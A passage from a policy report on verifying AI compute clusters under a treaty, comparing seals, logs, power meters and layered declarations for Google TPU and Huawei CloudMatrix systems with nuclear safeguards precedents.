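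There is now some experimental work on this third method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 NVL. The related data cover training, inference (running a finished model), non-AI work, and training hidden inside declared inference. TPUs and Ascend chips would need their own reference measurements, and inspectors could not tell from one chip's measurements which other chips it is working with.

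The level of detail in power readings also affects secrecy. According to Harack and colleagues, a thousand readings a second from one GPU can leak the data it is processing, while aggregated readings do not. Meters that measure whole racks at a slow rate would therefore suit both inspectors and the owner, though with larger errors. A TPU v4 pod would need 64 such meters to cover its chips.

### Seals and everyday repairs

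Physical inspection is the most mature remedy. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as data centre visits, can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet ready. Harack and colleagues think an owner already has ample tools to prove what equipment is in a building and how it is connected. Once inspectors have checked the cabling, they can point cameras at the racks and attach seals that show whether anyone has disturbed a connection. Most such measures reveal nothing about the computations, so the owner gives up little by accepting them. Nuclear inspectors already use seals, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) examines each of the IAEA's methods for possible use with AI.

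A sealing scheme has to allow for ordinary maintenance, and Google's failure rates suggest how often technicians would have to break seals. Zu and colleagues report that in an average TPU v4 pod, 0.08% of hosts, 0.005% of cables and 0.04% of optical switches fail each day. The right-hand column of the table converts these rates into failures per pod, assuming the cable rate applies to the optical links.

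| Part | Number in a pod | Share failing per day | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 1,024 | 0.08% | Six a week |
| Optical link | 6,144 | 0.005% | Two a week |
| Optical switch | 48 | 0.04% | One every seven weeks |

Some failures need no physical repair, so these are upper estimates of how often a seal would break. Even so, sealing every host would create constant work for inspectors at a site with dozens of pods. Sealing the optical switches and their fibre connections, which determine a pod's maximum size, would cause far fewer interruptions. For CloudMatrix384, the equivalent would be the four communication racks.

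A seal on a switch shows that nobody has changed its cabling since the last visit, but not whether its mirrors have moved, because they move without anyone opening the switch.

### Tamper-evident logs

To check groupings between visits, inspectors could ask the owner to make its logs tamper-evident. Each time the Pod Manager changed a connection, it would write a log entry and immediately send the inspectors a hash of it. Months later, the inspectors could request certain entries and recompute their hashes. If an entry had been changed, its new hash would not match the one they had received.

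At 32 bytes per hash, 40,000 changes a day would produce only about 1.3 megabytes of data. The cryptography is also mature, and Harack and colleagues regard commitments of this kind, in which an owner fixes a record before revealing it, as a basis for much of AI verification. But a hash proves only that an entry hasn't changed since the owner wrote it. Inspectors would need the independent reference to check whether the entry was true in the first place. A log would work well with a few trusted sensors, because inspectors could use the sensors to test entries the owner had already committed to.

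Inspectors could gain more confidence from remote attestation, in which a computer uses a secret key built into its hardware to prove which program it is running. This might be fairly practical at Google, where the Pod Manager runs on dedicated control servers separate from the TPUs. The parties could agree on a few servers from a supplier that both accept, without changing the TPUs. Inspectors would still depend on Google's switches to report their mirror positions correctly. At Huawei, the partition software has agents on the Qingtian cards in all 48 nodes of a supernode, so attestation would involve more of Huawei's own hardware.

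Nobody appears to have published a trial of either idea on the Pod Manager or on Huawei's management software.

### Chips that work only in a fixed group

Another proposal would build the limit into the chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, discuss a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. They wanted features that could make otherwise restricted chips acceptable for export. In a treaty, a fixed set would give a cluster a boundary that does not depend on cables or control software.

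The right group size would be hard to choose for Google. If the set were one cube, Google could no longer form larger slices. If it were a whole pod, Google could still regroup the cubes inside it, and the rule would mostly repeat what the port count already shows, though it would still apply if somebody moved the cables. Either way, Google would need a procedure for admitting replacement chips after repairs. For Huawei, a set of 384 packages would match the existing supernode and leave the partitions inside it unrestricted.

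This remedy is also the furthest from use. Harack and colleagues expect new on-chip mechanisms to take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI chips, whereas separate devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues warn that hardware security features have a mixed record at best, and that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated some from leading companies. With TPUs and Ascend chips, the company being inspected would also design the on-chip mechanism.

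### What the studies say about TPUs and Ascend chips

Much of this research goes back to *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, which Harack and colleagues name as the main inspiration for much of their report. In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model weights they were working on, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The snapshots could show which chips had trained the same model, regardless of the network connecting them. Harack and colleagues did not build on the snapshot mechanism because chips do not yet have it.

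Later studies offer more methods. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three do not depend on who designed the interconnect. An engineer who configures the Pod Manager or MatrixLink knows how large the slices or partitions are, and could confirm or contradict a declaration.

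These papers mention Google's and Huawei's hardware mainly in passing. Baker and colleagues suggest TPU-hours as something inspectors could count, and list both companies among those that have introduced or announced confidential computing, which lets outsiders confirm what program ran without seeing its data. Harack and colleagues say new on-chip mechanisms might require Huawei's cooperation. Cankaya and colleagues mention TPU pods in a footnote. None of these passages explains how to check a mirror setting or a software partition.

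The best technical guides for an inspector are still the papers by Google's and Huawei's engineers. A useful first experiment would fit independent sensors to three switches in one TPU v4 pod and compare a week of their readings with the Pod Manager's log. Huawei could offer a similar test on the RDMA links between two supernodes.

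## Declaring the current configuration or the largest possible one

Suppose an Ironwood superpod is running 40 separate jobs. Its owner could declare the 40 groups of chips in use (the current configuration), or one cluster of 9,216 chips, the most that the installed switches and fibres can join (the largest possible configuration). The case for the larger figure rests on how easily owners can regroup their chips. It has three premises:

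1. An agreement on AI training has to limit what a party could soon train, as well as what it is training now.
2. Owners can regroup chips in seconds, whereas reports arrive every quarter and inspections take days.
3. Ports and fibres set the size of the largest group. They change slowly, and inspectors can count them.

If all three hold, a declaration should give the largest possible configuration. Each of them needs some qualification.

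### Chips that serve ordinary users

A limit on what a party could train gives the other side some warning. If a treaty covered only the groups in use, a state could build a huge superpod, fill it with small jobs, and stay outside the rules until it merged the groups.

One objection to declaring the largest possible configuration is that many of the chips may never train a large model. Vasudev and Pichika suggest using the cubes left over from a 130-cube training job for experiments, tests and inference, and some superpods probably serve customers all day. The declaration would list all of these chips as a potential training cluster, so a company that mostly serves users could look like a developer of very large models.

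The hardware is the same, though. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes Ironwood as a chip for both training and inference, so a superpod that now serves customers could later train a model. Its owner would have to turn customers away, and they would notice, but a government could order the change anyway.

How much the overcount matters depends on what follows from the declaration. If a large entry only leads to more inspections, the owner loses staff time. If the treaty caps the size of clusters, the owner might have to dismantle machines that it uses only for customers. The largest possible configuration is therefore a better basis for declarations than for caps. An owner who wanted a smaller entry could disconnect some of the fibres and let inspectors seal the empty ports.

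### Regrouping in seconds, training for months

Google needs only about ten seconds to regroup its cubes, but reports under the American proposal of 2024 would have come quarterly, and the text in the Federal Register gave companies a further 14 days to correct an incomplete filing. Inspections can be slow too. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) reports that the IAEA's yearly stocktaking at a uranium enrichment plant can take ten inspectors five working days.

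The lower the cap on training, the less a periodic list of current groups can reveal, because a short run can fit between reports. A large run lasts much longer than a regrouping. Three Ironwood superpods working together at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed would need about 150 days for 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025. At least one quarterly report would fall within that time, and inspectors could visit more than once. But the same chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in about seven hours.

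Even during a long run, an owner could hide the grouping from inspectors. The owner could save the model's progress when the inspectors announced themselves, split the pod into small slices, and resume after they left. If inspectors came 14 times a year and each visit stopped training for a full day, the run would lose only about 4% of its time. Visits alone are therefore a poor check on the current configuration. Inspectors would also need a continuous record, such as a tamper-evident log that they could test with their own sensors.

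If an owner can train across separate groups over slow links without merging them, as Google has done across four regions, the speed at which the mirrors turn matters less. The current configuration is then even less informative, because two groups that an owner truthfully lists as separate might be training one model. The largest group the mirrors can form also may not be the largest that can train together, so a declaration of the maximum has to cover the slower links as well.

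### Where the largest group ends

Within a pod, the number of switch ports sets the maximum number of chips. A partly built pod needs two figures, because Google installs the optical switches first and adds cubes as they arrive. If an Ironwood superpod had all its switches but only 100 of its 144 cubes, its owner could declare 6,400 chips installed and a maximum of 9,216. The owner could also declare its deployment plans, since Zu and colleagues report that the Pod Manager already receives information about machines that Google plans to deploy.

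The networks between pods have no such natural edge, since Virgo can connect to other data centres and Jupiter to other sites. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) refers to "zettaflops across multiple superpods". Reaching one zettaflop, or 10^21 operations per second, in 8-bit arithmetic would take 24 Ironwood superpods, which could be on one campus or several. If "largest possible" meant everything that any network could reach, Google might have to declare its whole fleet as a single cluster, which would be accurate but of little use to inspectors.

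The parties could limit the group to one site or to links that meet a minimum bandwidth. A site limit is easy to apply, but it would combine every superpod on a campus into one group. A bandwidth limit looks more promising because the links inside a pod or supernode are much faster than those leading out of it. The table gives one-way speeds per package. For Ironwood's outward links, this assumes that Google Cloud's figure is one-way. For TPU 8t, the table lists an internal speed twice Ironwood's, as Gupta and Mugazambi describe.

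| System | Inside the pod or supernode (Gbit/s) | To other pods or supernodes (Gbit/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4,800 | 100 | 48 |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 350 or 700 | 27 or 14 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 3,136 | 400 | 8 |

A cut-off of 1,000 Gbit/s would put the edge of the group in the same place for all three systems, with room for error on both sides, but the number is arbitrary. The gap is much narrower for Huawei than for Ironwood, and the parties might have to raise the cut-off when outward links get faster. The declaration would also not show a run that spans several superpods unless it listed the slower links separately.

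### Centrifuges and unannounced visits

Uranium enrichment plants present a similar problem. A gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 in a gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. A plant that makes reactor fuel can run several cascades side by side. If the operator re-pipes them in series, so that the product of one feeds the next, the same centrifuges can make highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons.

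According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), governments took more than a decade to agree on how to check for this, in particular because of disputes over inspectors' access to sensitive areas. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which shared an enrichment project, struggled to agree even among themselves. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for the plant at Almelo without them.

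The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a set of talks among countries with centrifuge technology and the inspectorates, concluded on 4 February 1983. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the participants chose "limited frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, combined with inspections outside them. The same rules were to apply to all holders of the technology, and the approach limited the risk of revealing secrets.

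According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors make 4 to 14 unannounced visits a year to the cascade hall, and typically ask to enter within two hours of notifying the national authorities. They compare the pipes with reference photographs, look for cascades connected in series, and may measure the enrichment of the gas. The guide advises designers to make inspections easier by labeling the main pipes and running them where inspectors can follow them from end to end.

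The same method would work for the fibres in a Google data centre. The owner could label every fibre between the cubes and the optical switches, and inspectors could compare the layout with photographs from the previous visit. A new fibre from a cube in one superpod to the switches of another would correspond to a new pipe between cascades.

The comparison fails for the mirrors. In two hours they could regroup the chips about 700 times, at ten seconds each, and they are out of sight inside the switch. Uranium also leaves evidence. *Application of the limited frequency-unannounced access strategy measurement technology* describes a gamma-ray technique that shows whether the gas in a pipe is more than 20% uranium-235, and whether the pipe has previously held gas above that level. Light leaves no deposit in a fibre, so an inspector who arrived after a forbidden run had ended would find no physical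 trace of how the owner had grouped the chips.

### Declaring the design of a plant

Nuclear safeguards also include something close to a declaration of the largest possible configuration. For every plant under safeguards, a state gives the IAEA "design information", which includes the plant's purpose, layout and nominal capacity. Nominal capacity is what the plant was built to produce, regardless of its actual output in a given week. The state must supply this information before nuclear material enters a new plant and, since 1992, must also send a preliminary version as soon as it decides to build. The IAEA re-examines the information at least once a year, and inspectors check that the building still matches it.

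Google's order of construction would fit this timetable well. Google installs the switches first, so inspectors could confirm a pod's maximum size before most of its chips had arrived.

However, the IAEA relies mainly on accounting for nuclear material, with design information in a supporting role. Inspectors weigh and sample cylinders of uranium, so the misuse of a correctly declared plant should show up as a discrepancy. A data centre has no comparable balance to check, because it takes in electricity and data and produces weights, which anyone with access can copy. Chip-hours are the closest substitute, but inspectors would have to work them out largely from the owner's records. Confirming a pod's design would therefore reveal less about its use than the same check does at an enrichment plant.

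### Warheads by type and warheads as deployed

American and Russian negotiators have tried both kinds of declaration. START I, signed in 1991, used a method that resembled declaring the largest possible configuration. It rated each type of missile at a number of warheads. A missile of a type rated at eight counted as eight warheads even if it carried five, unless its owner had lowered the rating under the treaty's rules. Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than its rating.

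New START, the successor to START I, was closer to declaring the current configuration because it counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reports that ten of each side's 18 yearly inspections were for counting these warheads.

The newer method gave a more accurate picture of how many warheads the missiles carried, but a less complete one of how many they could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* describes several thousand American warheads in storage, enough to double the number on deployed missiles. New START partly made up for this by also limiting missiles, launchers and bombers. Each side could have at most 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

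Bombers were an exception to New START's actual count. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons and could carry several. A fixed number made sense for a weapon whose load can change quickly, which is an argument for using a fixed number for pods too. But one warhead was far below a bomber's maximum, so New START is not a precedent for declaring the largest load.

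Missiles also change much more slowly than slices. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time*, the number of warheads on American missiles varied from week to week, mainly because submarines went in and out of overhaul. Crews would have to open missiles one at a time to put the stored warheads back, which would probably take months for the whole force, so a count was still useful a month later. Adding a warhead to one missile also does not change what the other missiles can do, whereas merging two groups of chips can halve the time a training run takes.

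### Three superpods on one network

The choice of configuration can decide whether a site crosses a threshold. Suppose a company has three Ironwood superpods in one place, joined by Google's ordinary data-centre network. One superpod is running a training job on 130 cubes. Its other 14 cubes and the other two superpods are serving customers or running small experiments. Vasudev and Pichika confirm that cubes in different superpods can work together over the data-centre network, so the company could in principle use all three superpods for one job.

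Google Cloud lists each chip at 4,614 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 2,307 trillion in 16-bit. At the 8-bit rate, 9,216 chips perform about 4.25 × 10^19 operations per second, which matches the 42.5 exaflops that Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy give for a superpod. The American threshold is 10^20 operations per second, or 100 exaflops.

| What the company declares | Chips | Exaflops, 8-bit | Exaflops, 16-bit | H100-equivalents |
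|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running slice | 130 × 64 = 8,320 | 38.4 | 19.2 | 19,400 |
| The superpod | 144 × 64 = 9,216 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 21,500 |
| The linked site | 3 × 9,216 = 27,648 | 127.6 | 63.8 | 64,400 |

Only the linked site passes the threshold, and only in 8-bit arithmetic. Passing it in 16-bit arithmetic would take five superpods. Declaring the running slice instead of the whole superpod makes little difference here, because the job already fills 90% of its superpod. The choice would matter much more for a superpod full of small jobs.

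The company could also avoid reporting the site under the American texts, because each Ironwood chip has exactly 100 Gbit/s on the data-centre network. If speed is measured per chip, the network is just too slow to join the superpods under the 2023 order and far too slow under the 2024 proposal. A server of four chips has 400 Gbit/s, which is fast enough to join them under both. The site is therefore reportable only if the parties measure speed per server and capacity in 8-bit arithmetic.

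Declaring the linked site can also produce a large overcount, since about 70% of its 27,648 chips are not working on the training job. But if the company used all the chips for one run, it could perform 5 × 10^26 operations in about 150 days, compared with 500 days for the slice alone. Declaring only the slice would leave out this capacity, which is the most important fact about what the company could do next, while declaring only the linked site would treat three superpods with fairly slow links between them as one machine.

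### A declaration in layers

The parties do not have to choose a single figure. They could fill in a form with several layers, starting with the hardware that is hardest to change:

1. **Chip inventory.** The number of packages of each type, with serial numbers, the number of arithmetic dies in each, and an agreed speed rating.
2. **Fixed blocks.** The groups whose internal wiring only a technician can change.
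3. **Largest switchable group.** The most packages that the installed switches could join at 1,000 Gbit/s or more per package, in one direction, together with the number installed so far.
4. **Links between groups.** The speed of the slower networks, and which other groups and sites they reach.
5. **Events that require notice.** The changes that the owner has to report before the next regular update.

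MIRI's draft register already covers most of the inventory and some interconnect information. The main additions here are the largest switchable group and the notices. The table shows the first four layers for the three superpods and for a site with four CloudMatrix384 supernodes, using Zuo and colleagues' speeds for Huawei's hardware.

| Layer | Three Ironwood superpods | Four CloudMatrix384 supernodes |
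|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | 27,648 packages with two arithmetic dies each; 2,307 TFLOP/s per package in 16-bit; 64,400 H100-equivalents | 1,536 packages with two arithmetic dies each; 752 TFLOP/s per package in 16-bit; 1,167 H100-equivalents |
| Fixed blocks | 432 cubes of 64 packages | 192 servers of eight packages |
| Largest switchable group | 9,216 packages, three times over | 384 packages, four times over |
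| Links between groups | Data-centre network, 100 Gbit/s per package | RDMA plane, 400 Gbit/s per package |

Moving Google's mirrors or changing Huawei's software settings would not alter anything in the table. The table does not list the running slice, so the company would not have to revise its declaration when the 130-cube job ended.

The Google site has about 55 times the computing capacity of the Huawei site, but each Huawei package has four times the outward bandwidth of an Ironwood chip, and about twelve times as much relative to computing speed. By this measure, Huawei's supernodes are better equipped than Google's Ironwood superpods to be linked for a single training run. A form that records only one total for each site would not show this difference.

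An inspector could also use the layers to apply different rules. If a treaty limited the size of closely connected machines, the inspector would look at the largest switchable group. If it followed the American texts, the inspector would combine groups whose links were fast enough. If the parties later changed the threshold, they could recalculate from the same entries without a new round of declarations.

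### Which changes require notice

A notice rule should cover changes that make an entry wrong, but not those that owners make routinely. The notice periods below are illustrative, except the 14 days for moving chips, which comes from MIRI's draft.

| Event | When the owner reports it |
|---|---|
| A decision to build a new pod or supernode | Soon after the decision |
| Chips arriving at or leaving the site | 14 days before |
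| New switches, ports or fibres that enlarge a switchable group | 14 days before |
| Faster links between groups, or a first link to another site | 14 days before |
| A job that uses more than one switchable group | Before it starts |
| A job above an agreed number of operations | Before it starts |
| Replacement of a failed part with one of the same type | In the next quarterly update |
| New mirror positions or software partitions inside a group | No notice, but the owner keeps a log |

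At the three-superpod site, the company could start, stop or reshape the 130-cube job without notice, as long as the job stayed within one superpod and below the agreed number of operations. The company would have to report the change before extending the job to a second superpod, even though the cabling would stay the same. The same would apply to a Huawei job that used two supernodes.

The treaty's cap would have to determine how many operations trigger a notice. At 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, the 130-cube slice would pass MIRI's reporting level of 10^22 operations in about 15 minutes, so almost every large job would need a notice. If the level were 10^25, the slice would take ten days to reach it, and notices would be much rarer. But under MIRI's cap of 10^24, the slice could complete a forbidden run in about a day, so a notice sent after the start might reach inspectors too late.

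An owner could still break the rule by running a job across two superpods without giving notice. The notice requirement would not prevent this, but it would make the violation clear. If traffic sensors later showed weeks of steady exchanges between the two superpods, the owner could not claim that it had only rearranged its chips.

### The cost in secrecy

Each party would learn from the inventory how much computing the other has and how fast it is growing. China might object that American officials could use Huawei's entries to judge how well US export controls were working. Google might worry about competitors if its entries leaked. The size of the largest group is less sensitive, because both companies have published it for their main systems. Notices of large jobs would probably be the hardest to accept, since they would reveal when a developer was about to begin a major run and roughly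 how big it would be.

Nuclear inspectors have ways to limit what they learn. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal details of centrifuge rotors and bearings. It typically keeps sensitive drawings and photographs at the plant, in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. Operators can also ask for managed access, which lets them cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still do their job. Similarly, inspectors at a Google site would need to know how many ports a switch has, but not how its mirrors work. The owner could send the treaty body only the totals for each group and keep the detailed fibre map on site under joint seal.

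A treaty would need such measures more than a domestic rule does, because the government reading a declaration could be the one the owner most wants to keep it from. Under the American proposal, the law would have barred the government from publishing companies' answers unless the President decided that secrecy was contrary to national defence. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

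### The cost in paperwork

If each Ironwood superpod started about 100 jobs of one cube or more a day, a rule that required a notice for every new slice would produce roughly 27,000 notices a quarter at the three-superpod site. Under the layered rules, most of those jobs would need no notice.

Repairs would still create some work. If the three superpods' 6,912 servers fail as often as TPU v4 servers do, at 0.08% a day, technicians would deal with about 500 failures a quarter. Some failures would need no new parts, but the owner would have to update the serial numbers of any chips it replaced. Software could do most of this updating from Google's existing database. The four CloudMatrix384 supernodes have only 192 servers, so their updates would be much shorter.

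Checking the entries would take more effort than compiling them. If the treaty body sent ten inspectors for five days, as the IAEA may do for its yearly stocktaking at an enrichment plant, each inspector would have to visit nearly nine of the 432 cubes a day. They could count the cubes at that pace, but they would have little time to read the serial numbers of the 64 chips in each. They would more likely count every cube, read the serial numbers in a random sample, and spend the rest of the visit on the switches and fibres.
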